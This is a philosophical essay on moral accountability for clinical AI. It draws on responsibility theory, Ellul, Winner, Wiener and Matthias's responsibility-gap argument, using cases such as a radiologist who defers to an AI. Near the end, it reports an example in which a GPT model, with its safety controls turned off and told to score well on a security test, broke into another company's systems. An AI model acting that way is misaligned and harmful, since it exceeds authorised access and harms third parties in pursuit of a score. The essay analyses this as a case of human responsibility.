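# Losing Control of the Technologies We Design: Autonomy, Moral Accountability and Clinical AI

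## What control, autonomy and accountability mean, and what clinical AI is

People who build machines usually expect to control them, and others expect the builders to answer for what the machines do. Some philosophers argue that when people can no longer control what they build, they become less self-governing, and nobody can fairly hold them accountable for the results. Clinical AI is machine-learning software that diagnoses, predicts, recommends or acts in the care of patients. It is a hard test of this argument because its makers and users often cannot predict what it will conclude about a given patient or explain the conclusion afterwards.

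Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, illustrate the problem with an invented case, the deferential radiologist. A radiologist studies a patient's X-ray and suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system, whose diagnostic record is better than his, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He defers to it, perhaps because he has wrongly overruled such a system before, and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment comes too late, and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have stood by his own judgement.

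Who, if anyone, is to blame? The radiologist followed the source that was more likely to be right. The makers (the designers, programmers and companies behind the system) supplied something more accurate than the doctor who used it. Software cannot deserve blame. Later sections return to this case because rival views of responsibility lead to different conclusions about it.

### The two conditions of responsibility

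Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible. The control condition requires that the person had enough influence over the action or outcome. The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, enough about the action and its likely results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents the usual view that each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient.

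A driver who hits a parked car because the brakes failed without warning lacked control and has an excuse. A driver who had ignored a brake warning light for a month would not. The encyclopedia's example for knowledge is John, who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems blameless, unless he failed to read a conspicuous sign above the button warning that it starts the treadmill. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, include this kind of exception in both the control and knowledge conditions. Loss of control is an excuse only if it does not result from recklessness, and ignorance is an excuse only if it does not result from negligence.

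Aristotle describes both excuses and their limits in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BCE. A man carried off by the wind acts under compulsion, because the cause lies outside him and he contributes nothing. A man who gives someone a drink to save their life, but kills them with it, acts from ignorance of the particular circumstances. Aristotle pardons both men, but he does not pardon ignorance that people bring on themselves. He notes that lawmakers doubled the penalties for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have chosen not to get drunk. He also describes a man who made himself ill by disobeying his doctors. The man can no longer choose to be well, just as someone who has thrown a stone cannot get it back, but each could have acted differently at first. A company that releases software it can no longer control is in a somewhat similar position, provided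 that it could have known what it was releasing.

The most influential modern account of control comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises. They start from a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Jones is considering an action, and Black will make him do it if he wavers. Jones acts for his own reasons without wavering, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that the action must come from the person's own process of deliberation and that this process must respond to reasons. A hypnotised person lacks guidance control because they would behave the same way whatever reasons there were to stop. Because guidance control does not require the power to prevent the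 outcome, later writers could adapt it to machines under the name "meaningful human control".

By this standard, the radiologist controlled his decision to defer. He weighed the system's record against his own and would presumably have decided differently if its record had been worse. He had no such control over the system's output for the X-ray.

His knowledge is harder to judge, because philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee. Some require a belief that the action might lead to this particular kind of harm, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed. The radiologist and the system's makers knew that it sometimes erred, and the makers could have given its error rate, but none of them knew that it would err on this patient. They may all have known enough to meet the looser standard, but it is doubtful that any of them met a stricter one.

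The proviso about culpable ignorance can lead to a regress. Suppose John is to blame for not knowing what the button did because he had thrown away the instruction booklet. If he didn't know that throwing it away was wrong, then that ignorance must also come from an earlier fault, and the same question arises about that fault. Some philosophers accept this and conclude that people deserve blame far less often than we suppose. Others reply that it is enough that John could and should have found out. In clinical AI, tracing blame back in this way leads from decisions at the bedside to the hospital's decision to buy a system and the makers' decision to build it.

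Philosophers dispute both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list some who treat knowledge as part of control and others who deny that there is a separate epistemic condition. Attributionists think a person can deserve blame for something outside their control if it reveals what they value. The argument about technology relies on the standard view, so anyone who rejects that view can easily reject the argument.

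### Answering, blame and liability

The radiologist may be responsible in one sense and not in another. His decision delayed the treatment, so he is part of the cause of what happened. But causing something does not by itself make a person blameworthy. For example, someone might flip a switch and set off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

Answerability, in its plainest sense, means being rightly open to a demand for reasons. The patient's family may ask the radiologist why he did not order a biopsy, and he owes them a reply even if he had good reasons. Blame goes further than a demand for reasons, and P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped most later work, tied it to emotions such as resentment, which people feel in response to ill will or disregard. An explanation can show that resentment would be out of place, for example because the harm was unforeseeable.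 Moral accountability, which Habli and colleagues use interchangeably with moral responsibility, covers both openness to blame and the demand to answer and make amends.

Strawson's followers distinguish excuses from exemptions. An excuse clears someone who can generally be blamed for what they do, while an exemption applies to someone, such as a small child, who can't reasonably be expected to do better. Lang and colleagues treat AI as something that by definition cannot be blamed. If the software is exempt and every person involved has an excuse, nobody can be blamed for the harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

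Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. Under product law, a company may have to pay for a defect that it took all reasonable care to avoid. Moral fault can also exist without liability, since a surgeon who operates carelessly but by luck does no harm may deserve blame and owe nothing.

"Responsibility" sometimes means a duty that someone has from now on. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers lobbied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The providers wanted the regulator to settle these duties before anything went wrong. Breaking such a duty can later be grounds for blame.

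### People's autonomy and machines' independence

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to govern their life and choices by their own reasons and values. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes, and then criticises, a family of theories that set two conditions for autonomy: people must govern their behaviour by their will, and their will by what they value. Someone who acts on a compulsion they reject fails the second condition.

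Engineers use the word "autonomy" differently. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) adopts a definition of machine autonomy as working with little or no human intervention after release. Operational independence is a better name for this. A thermostat has some of this independence but no values to govern itself by. A machine's gain in independence therefore doesn't automatically reduce a person's autonomy, and a claim that it does needs an argument.

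Autonomy also means different things for makers and clinicians. For makers, the worry is that a product may stop serving purposes they would endorse and that they can do little about it. Clinicians are autonomous when they judge cases by their own professional reasons. The radiologist's deference does not obviously conflict with this, since he had a good reason to defer. A colleague who clicks "agree" because the queue is long has a weaker claim to autonomy, though both leave the same entry in the patient's file.

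Pat:ients' autonomy consists largely of understanding and agreeing to what others do to them. Ranisch and Salloch date its rise to the second half of the twentieth century, when it also became less common for doctors to decide on patients' behalf. Patients can lose autonomy even when nobody else does. For example, a clinic may choose an AI system carefully but never tell patients that it analyzes their scans.

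### How a model learns

Most older medical software follows rules that someone wrote. Habli and colleagues give infusion pumps and pacemakers as examples, where programmers defined the critical functions tightly so that the device would behave predictably. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image-reading AI, gets its rules in another way. The mammogram system from Google that Lang and colleagues describe shows the usual steps:

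1. The makers gather examples with known answers, in this case 91,000 mammograms from women in Britain and the United States whose diagnoses were already on record.
2. The network takes in each image as a grid of pixel values and passes the numbers through layers of small calculations. Each calculation multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, and hands on a result. The last layer produces a score for cancer, say 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.
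3. A formula compares the score with the known answer. If the woman had cancer, the answer was 1, and the error is large.
4. An algorithm works backwards through the layers and finds how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error: new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error).
5. The process repeats over the whole collection, usually many times. The makers then try the network on mammograms that it has not met before and compare its missed cancers and false alarms with those of radiologists.

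The makers choose the examples, the arrangement of the layers, the measure of error and when to stop training, but nobody writes down what a tumour looks like. The rule the network learns is spread across its weights. The makers can print out every weight, but they cannot find in them a reason for calling a particular shadow benign. Opacity means that people cannot follow how a system gets from input to output, and an opaque system is called a "black box". The makers can find out by testing how often the network errs, but not which patients it will be wrong about.

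Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the contrast within a single clinical task. The traditional approach in critical care was to aim for a mean arterial blood pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they stopped helping, and then start drugs that raise the pressure. A programmer could write those steps as rules. The AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London that Habli and colleagues examined in 2020, has no target pressure. Its developers set the goal of avoiding deaths, and it learned from the records of thousands of patients which treatments tended to achieve that. It uses 48 features of a patient's record to recommend doses for each four-hour window. One danger is that it might recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much, because hospitals cannot record some fluid losses electronically.

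### Types of clinical AI

The AI Clinician was an advisory tool, like the system in the radiologist's case. Such tools make recommendations, and a clinician decides. Other systems act, or trigger action, without anyone reviewing the output first. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, place clinical software on a spectrum between these two kinds and draw the line where no human has to review the output before clinical action is taken. Their examples include tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays in places with few radiologists. They conclude that patients there may receive a classification that no clinician has checked, though they infer this from guidance on deploying the software, not from observing clinics.

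A pilot in Utah uses both arrangements. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), doctors were to review its output for the first 250 patients, which keeps a clinician's judgement involved much as an advisory tool does. After that stage, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says, the AI sends the prescription to the pharmacy if all safety checks pass. No physician needs to approve each renewal, although some cases escalate to one automatically. State and federal law do not ordinarily allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic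 Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the state senator behind the waiver law said that the project supports human judgement and does not replace it. That is hard to reconcile with the company's description. Utah's medical board wants the pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

Systems also differ in whether they change after release. A locked model stays fixed, so the same scan gets the same score in December as in January, while an adaptive model keeps changing in use. Doctronic says it never uses its patients' data to train AI models, so its software appears to be locked at least in that respect, though the company could still release a new version. The closest current example of adaptation is agentic AI, in which networks of software agents plan and carry out tasks in several steps.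 Ranisch and Salloch describe agents that store what happened in earlier encounters, evaluate their past decisions and refine their strategies. So far, researchers have tried such networks in healthcare mostly in exploratory studies. An agent with a memory can behave differently next month even if its weights stay the same, so locking the model does not fix the behaviour of the whole system. If the whole system is locked, its makers can at least test exactly what patients will use.

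The argument starts from the claim that the people who make and use learned systems often cannot control what those systems do in a particular case, or know enough to foresee and explain it. On this view, people who lose control of what they have built also lose part of their ability to govern their lives by their own reasons and values. It is unfair to hold people accountable for what they could neither control nor foresee, unless they were at fault for lacking that control or foresight, so there may be nobody whom a harmed patient can justly blame.

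## The view that technology beyond its makers' control makes people less free

People feared losing control of their inventions long before clinical AI. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) lists Thomas Carlyle, Mark Twain and George Orwell among those who felt this fear. He also quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who, looking back on his own field, concluded that technical civilisation had "gone far beyond any control through human forces". These writers worried about freedom more than blame, and about whole systems of machines, offices, armies and roads more than any single device. *Epistemological Luddism* (Nordmann, 2021) contrasts Winner's question of whether people surrounded by such technology still govern themselves with today's arguments about who is responsible for a self-driving car.

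### Ellul on technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gives the most uncompromising version of this view in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964). His subject is "technique", his term for all the methods, in any field, that people have worked out rationally for efficiency, such as assembly lines, filing systems and advertising campaigns. He claims that technique now develops by its own laws, and that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy".

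Ellul has to show why people lose autonomy when technique gains it, since two neighbouring countries can both govern themselves. He argues that technical methods work only if their results are predictable, and people are unpredictable. They get tired, lose heart and change their minds. He notes that a tenth of all telephone calls went to a wrong number through human error. Engineers therefore take people out of the process where they can. As early as 1952, automatic pilots could take off and land in certain supersonic aircraft. Ellul compares the person who remains to "a slug inserted into a slot machine", who starts the operation but takes no part in it.

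When organisations cannot remove people, they adapt them to the technology. Ellul gives the example of the jet pilot. Trainers spin him in a centrifuge until he blacks out, and he does best without too much initiative. One test pilot had to give up the job because his wife met him every evening in tears of joy, which made him think about accidents.

Ellul also denies that people really choose between techniques. In a passage that Winner quotes, he argues that they compare the results and take the most efficient method, which a machine could do just as well. This argument bears most directly on medicine, and it seems too strong. The deferential radiologist followed the system because it had the better record. If he did so because he wanted his patient to get the right diagnosis, he was acting on his own values, however predictable the decision was. Ellul would have to show that the radiologist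 could not have given weight to anything else.

*Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) explains that, for Ellul, people may still govern individual technologies, but the whole complex of them has outgrown human control and threatens responsibility as well as freedom.

### Winner's three mechanisms

Winner took the idea from Ellul and tried to demystify it. He admits that autonomous technology is on the surface a "patently bizarre" notion and treats it as a symptom to be diagnosed. Something is autonomous, he says, if it governs itself and is not under an external law. Human will is the law that ought to govern technology. If it does not, people who depend on technology live under arrangements that nobody willed, and to that extent something outside them governs their lives. He describes several ways this could happen without any machine having a will of its own.

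He uses "technological drift" to mean the build-up of unintended effects from innovations that people chose. His best case comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders soon took it up because it let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter close to their animals, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not keep up with the cost of the machines, so they sold their stock and gave up herding. A highly egalitarian society became hierarchical very quickly.

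An invented example shows the same pattern. A hospital buys software that ranks waiting emergency patients by risk. Nurses start at the top of the list, and managers plan staffing around it. After a few years, though nobody decided it should be this way, a patient near the bottom has trouble getting anyone's attention, whatever the nurse at the desk thinks.

Drift also weakens the usual political remedy. People can organise against a change only once they know that it will hurt them, and by then it has often taken hold. Winner calls this the politics of "barndoor closure". He thinks some of these effects could have been foreseen. City authorities, for example, could easily have seen that traffic noise was rising and limited it before it damaged anyone's health. He describes unintended consequences as "not not intended" because the original plan seldom includes anything to prevent them. People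 expect a new technology to do more than its stated purpose, welcome the pleasant surprises as progress and put up with the rest. Drift is therefore a poor excuse, because people who settle for not knowing the effects are close to negligent.

The technological imperative concerns what a device needs in order to work. Anyone who chooses a device to get a result must also supply whatever the device depends on, and whatever those things depend on in turn. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, when textile machinery created a demand for coal and steam engines, the engines needed iron, and making iron needed more coal. Transporting all this required railways, which needed more iron. Winner's own example is the heart transplant. Hearts became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them, and a hospital that wanted to offer the operation then needed a supply.

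The pressure is moral as well as practical. Once people rely on electricity for their basic needs, anyone who objects to another power station looks malicious or mad. Winner concedes that this is not unique to technology, and compares it to having a child, which also commits people to a long series of further acts. The comparison slightly weakens his case, because few people would call parents unfree for having to clothe their children. Such commitments seem to reduce freedom only where people could not have known what they were taking on, or where the people who bear the burden did not choose it. Winner thinks both are common, because the requirements often become clear late and relatively few people make the choices that bind everyone else.

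Winner coined the term "reverse adaptation" for adjusting human ends to suit the available means. American schools in the 1970s prepared pupils for multiple-choice tests that a computer could mark. The tests could not measure writing, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing it. Large organisations also adapt in this way when they look for a purpose to fit their equipment, as NASA did after it had put people on the Moon. Ellul gives the example of mechanised bakeries, which failed at first because dough did not behave as the machines required, and later succeeded because people's taste in bread changed.

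In another hypothetical case, a hospital team wants its patients to recover well at home. Its software can't measure that, but it can count how many patients return within thirty days, so the team works to lower that number. New doctors learn that good care means a low number, and eventually a colleague's question about how the patients are recovering seems off topic.

Drift and the imperative make it harder for people to act on their values, while reverse adaptation changes the values themselves. The hospital team could meet both conditions for autonomy that Susan Wolf describes and still have taken its values from the software it was supposed to direct. Reverse adaptation is Winner's most serious charge and the hardest to test, because the people affected would not report any loss. His evidence consists of examples, and he says the patterns are not universal.

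### Wiener on machines that nobody can interrupt

Ellul and Winner wrote about systems with people in every part of them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, worried more narrowly about single machines that learn. He argued that a machine can produce things that people did not put into it. His evidence was a program that played draughts. It scored each possible move on weighted factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it reviewed its past games and looked for the weights that best fit the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

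Wiener worried that designers who build machines in this way no longer understand many of the steps by which the machine reaches a conclusion, and that the machine may work faster than they can follow. He compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules could win on points by sacrificing the country's survival.

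Only half of this worry applies to the AI Clinician, the sepsis system. Its four-hour windows will usually leave a doctor time to step in, but the doctor may be unable to tell from the recommendation whether to do so.

Wiener also thought that people want two incompatible things from machines, complete intelligence and complete subservience. He gave the example of a Roman slaveholder who wanted his Greek philosopher slave to be clever and obedient, and often ended up doing what the slave thought best. If Wiener was right, makers who build a more capable machine give up some control on purpose, as part of what they are selling.

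### Frankenstein's fault

Winner uses *Frankenstein* to discuss what makers owe after giving up control. He thinks the films have badly misrepresented Mary Shelley's novel, which has no stolen criminal brain or random rampage. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs out of the room. When it comes to his bedside, smiling and holding out a hand, he runs again, and in the morning he leaves the house. The creature teaches itself to speak and read. More than two years later it meets him on an icy slope in the Alps and offers to do its duty by him and by mankind if he does his duty by it. Victor agrees to build it a companion, but he becomes afraid of what the pair might do and tears the unfinished body to pieces, and the creature then kills his bride.

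Winner faults Victor for deserting his creation. Victor made something powerful and gave no thought to its place among people. At first he believed that it would be perfect, and later that it was a disaster he could do nothing about, and each belief gave him a reason not to look after it. The French sociologist Bruno Latour later took much the same view in his essay "Love Your Monsters", arguing that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not making it. If they are right, Victor cannot use his loss of control as an excuse, because he brought it about himself, as Aristotle's disobedient patient brought about his own illness. A company that sold a diagnostic system and never checked how hospitals were using it would be in much the same position.

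Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who held that people's responsibility grows with their technical power, placed the duty before release. According to *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* (Dorrestijn, 2015), Jonas wanted a new unconditional moral rule for the technical age, based on precaution, that nobody should apply a technology until there is proof that it does not endanger humanity's survival. A misread X-ray does not endanger humanity's survival, so the rule settles little about most clinical software. The link between responsibility and power applies more easily, so a company whose software reads a million patients' scans has more responsibility than a doctor who reads a few thousand.

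Winner's call for care is hard to reconcile with his account of reverse adaptation. If people's aims have already adjusted to a system, it is hard to see who would notice that it needed attention. His practical suggestion is "epistemological luddism", which means unplugging a system for a while to learn from its absence. Nordmann quotes him proposing a week or a month, and describing how he had his students spend a week without some technology they depended on and write down what happened. People would probably find out within a week what they have come to rely on, but they may need longer to notice what they have stopped wanting.

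### The objection that such talk excuses the people in charge

Some critics think that the idea of technology beyond human control hides human choices and excuses people from responsibility. Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American military economy, replied to talk of runaway weapons that "Men may be captives, but only of other men", and wanted to know who the top decision-makers were. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained in 1976 that even the most senior managers now presented themselves as innocent victims of a technology they accepted no responsibility for and did not even pretend to understand. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime.

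Ellul's argument is easy to criticize here because his examples of inevitability involve human decisions. He calls it inevitable that people cleared forests in Brazil to grow sugar cane, which caused ruinous erosion, because any engineer or economist of the time would have approved. Even if they would all have made the same decision, it was still a decision. He also remarks that there is no time for precautions when dividends or the salvation of the proletariat are at stake. This implies that somebody preferred the dividends to the precautions, and it would be useful to know who did.

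Winner is more careful. He grants that the criticism makes "a great deal of sense", rejects Speer's excuse, and invites readers to send him lists of technological changes that people really did choose. But he replies that even the people in charge may be unable to control technology. In August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered Germany's armies to mobilise, had second thoughts the same day, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke told him that it could not be done. Each of the forty army corps needed 140 trains, and as many again for supplies, all running to a fixed timetable.

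Yet Barbara Tuchman, the historian from whom Winner takes the story, points to evidence that the army could have halted. Winner passes over this quickly because the Kaiser still experienced a machine that he could not stop, but the evidence seems to matter much more than he allows. If the army could have halted, the Kaiser lost control to Moltke and not to the railway timetable, as Melman would have expected. Similarly, a hospital has reason to ask for proof when a supplier says that a feature cannot be switched off.

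The objection is weaker in cases of drift. No general misled the Skolt herders, and nobody decided to make their society unequal. Winner's argument holds up best in cases like theirs, where many people each made a sensible choice and nobody controlled the combined result.

### The objection that tools have always shaped their users

Other critics dispute the idea of freedom behind this view. Ellul writes as if people would govern themselves if technique did not interfere. Mediation theorists, of whom the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek is the best known, deny that people ever lived that way, because tools have always helped to shape what they notice, want and do. One of Latour's examples is the heavy fob on a hotel key. Guests leave the key at the desk because of the fob, not because their sense of duty has grown stronger, yet hardly anyone would say that the fob had made them less free.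 If most technology is like this, people who lack full mastery over it have not lost anything they once had.

de Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, apply this theory to diagnosis, together with a related one about how technology changes moral norms over time. They complain that ethicists concentrate on "hard impacts", such as the rate of misdiagnosis, and neglect "soft impacts", such as changes in what counts as good practice or in what doctors have to answer for. One of their cases is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which learned from the data of a single New York cancer hospital with generally affluent patients. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its recommendations leaned towards American prescribing, although Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. The software did not replace their judgement.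 It gave them something further to judge, and they needed enough experience to do so. The two authors add that doctors who come to regard such output as objective may lose the confidence to disagree with it.

Dorrestijn reports Winner's worry that this line of research has lost its critical spirit. If technology influences people everywhere and always, it becomes difficult to object to any particular influence. Dorrestijn agrees with Verbeek that people and their tools are inseparable, but thinks this states the ethical problem without answering it. He turns to Michel Foucault's late work, which treated freedom as a practice. On that view, people are free to the extent that they examine what shapes them and try to go beyond it, and they can do this well or badly with any technology.

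Mediation theorists seem right that a tool's influence is not enough to make anyone unfree, and this defeats Ellul's claim that people lose autonomy simply because technology gains it. The argument from reverse adaptation still holds, at least where people can no longer notice how a tool has shaped their aims or can do nothing about it. The Taiwanese oncologists could notice because they had learned about doses without Watson, but doctors who first learned about doses from Watson might not.

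### One harm inside a large system

Nearly all of this concerns whole systems over many years. It helps to explain how a hospital can come to depend on software whose effects nobody there chose, and why its staff may no longer think to ask for anything else. It does not settle whether the deferential radiologist deserves blame for one biopsy he failed to recommend. His profession's habits may have changed gradually over a decade, but he still had the scan, suspected a problem and had the authority to act.

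When Winner does discuss blame, he mainly shows how large organisations let their members escape it. Lieutenant William Calley stood trial for the massacre of civilians at My Lai, in the Vietnam War, and his defence argued that he was a cipher in the army's vast machinery. His superiors said that they had not known what was happening in the field. "Both proximity and distance count as excuses", Winner writes, and everyone is safe except the victims. This plainly disgusts him, but he offers no test for telling a good excuse from a bad one.

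Winner comes closer to the problem of clinical AI in a short passage on learning programs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had argued that a programmer may set up a program that evolves in ways he cannot foresee or even comprehend, and so has neither full responsibility nor full credit for what it does. Minsky was thinking of achievements such as winning at draughts. Winner observes that, by the same reasoning, nobody could hold the programmer fully responsible if the program did something devastating. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a general argument of this kind about machines that learn.

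## The view that makers who lose control cannot be held responsible

Minsky was talking about one programmer and one program, but Matthias's *The responsibility gap* turns the same thought into a general argument about machines that learn. His examples include lifts, a robot dog and a program that looks for cancer cells. He thinks society must either do without such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together.

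### What an operating manual does

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, we hold the operator responsible for what happens, and if it doesn't, we hold the manufacturer responsible. This division is fair because the operating manual describes how the machine will respond to whatever the operator does, so she can predict its behavior and use it as she chooses. When she switches the machine on and uses it as specified, she accepts both control and responsibility from the manufacturer.

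The manual can be common knowledge rather than a document. People use candles without reading instructions because they already know what candles do. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because that isn't something people understand candles to do.

Sometimes neither is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth might be steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks we would blame nobody and would share the cost, as we do through taxes and insurance. So he accepts that harm without a culprit already occurs, but he worries that learning machines will make it far more common.

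Suppose the vehicle learns to choose its route from stored pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the route depended on pictures the vehicle took after landing. Nobody could have included that route in the manual, which was finished before the vehicle took those pictures.

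Matthias gives a similar example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting, which costs her company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but that would not let it predict her wait that morning. Matthias adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This exception seems more important than he allows, since makers still control what they tell customers even when they have lost control of the product.

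### From coder to creator

To show that makers are losing control, Matthias goes through the programming techniques of his day and asks what the programmer gives up with each.

A conventional programmer writes every statement herself. She can inspect the machine's memory, explain each step to a colleague and change any line that turns out to be wrong. Any error in the program is her own, so it is fair to hold her responsible for it.

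She gives up a little control with symbolic systems, such as the expert systems that advised doctors on diagnosis. She writes down facts and rules, and a separate program searches for the conclusions that follow from them. She no longer decides, and may not know, the order in which the program applies the rules. But she can still read the rules, so she can find a bad one and correct it.

With a neural network, she no longer has rules to read and can only give it test cases and check the output. Matthias compares this to examining a student, since we cannot look inside other people's heads either. He adds that she cannot see what the network has failed to learn. An expert reading a list of rules may notice that one is missing, but with a network somebody has to think to test for what is missing.

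A system that uses reinforcement learning tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Matthias assumes that it keeps doing this while in use, so the product is never finished. For example, if there is a week-long conference on floor 34, the lifts should learn to wait there and then unlearn the habit when the delegates leave. Tests done now cannot settle how such a system will behave later. And since it learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works, so the maker cannot remove them all and has to permit some deliberately.

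To find a way through a maze, a genetic algorithm generates many random sequences of left and right turns, discards those that keep hitting walls and recombines the rest. The maker still chooses the symbols, "left" and "right", and knows what each one means. In genetic programming, the computer evolves whole programs, so the maker no longer chooses the symbols or knows what they mean, and a layer of code that no person wrote separates her from the product.

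A mobile agent can act where its maker cannot see it. An agent, in Matthias's sense, is a program or robot that moves about and acts without supervision, such as a search engine's crawler or a robot vacuum cleaner. If it does something wrong, its maker may find out too late to intervene. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

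By this point, Matthias says, the programmer has gone from coder to "creator of software organisms". Some of the control she gave up has passed to the environment in which the machine learns. That environment includes everyone who uses the machine, but none of them controls the machine either.

The losses of control that Matthias presents as a steady progression are largely separate. A crawler can run entirely on rules that somebody wrote, and a neural network can stay unchanged on a hospital server for years. A maker who cannot read what her product has learned may still be able to stop it from changing, or to watch everything it does. How far his argument applies to a clinical product therefore depends on which kinds of control its makers have lost.

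### A diagnosis with no doctor present

Matthias's medical example is a program that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this made false alarms more common. A healthy person who is told they have lung cancer may suffer badly and spend money they cannot spare, so it matters who is responsible for the mistake. Matthias thinks the programmers are not responsible, because every diagnostician makes mistakes, and the programmers designed the program to favour the less dangerous kind and made its limits clear beforehand.

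Matthias argues that having a human expert confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it is a trivial remedy that would defeat the machine's purpose. People built the machine for places that have no expert, and nobody would need it if an expert could always be there. He makes the same point about machines that work too fast for anyone to follow, or that have more information than the person watching them. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) adds that such machines have wider senses and perfect memories.

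This is a good reply to anyone who wants an expert to check every slide, but it is less convincing against cheaper arrangements. The clinic could send only the positive results to a pathologist in the city, who would catch many of the false alarms, the errors that the designers chose to risk. Matthias also remarks that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But if a health ministry chose to send machines to villages instead of doctors, someone made that decision, and the villagers can ask them for reasons.

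### The argument in steps

Lang and colleagues reduce Matthias's argument to two premises and a conclusion. A longer version shows more of what he takes for granted:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person could control and predict it well enough.
2. Some of what learning machines do is beyond anyone's ability to control or predict well enough, whether they made the machine or operate it.
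3. Nobody is at fault for this, because society needs these machines and simpler, more predictable ones could not do the work.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Therefore, when a learning machine causes harm, it is sometimes unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias spends most of his 2004 paper defending premise 2. He supports premise 3 only briefly, by saying that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simple programs and that most citizens would not want to give them up. He says almost nothing there to defend premise 4.

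People who think that somebody is always responsible usually attack premise 2 or 3. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) denies that people lose control in the relevant sense, because whatever a learned system does follows from what people intended and how they trained it. In one of its examples, an operator turned off a GPT model's safety controls and told it only to score well on a security test, and the model broke into another company's systems because that was the quickest way to score well. Responsibility is easy to assign in this case because turning off the safety controls looks reckless. But the paper concedes that nobody may be able to predict exactly when a system will fail or how badly. Matthias could therefore accept that every failure has a human origin and still say that nobody could have foreseen a particular one.

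Others accept that the output was unpredictable but argue that someone is still at fault. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes the view that opacity is one more factor for people to consider before using a system, and that they remain accountable if they use it anyway.

Those who think a different kind of control is enough reject premise 1 as it stands. They agree that responsibility requires control, but deny that this means steering or predicting each output. Those who want people to take responsibility even when they are not at fault can accept all four premises, and the conclusion where blame is concerned, but they hold that someone must still take responsibility.

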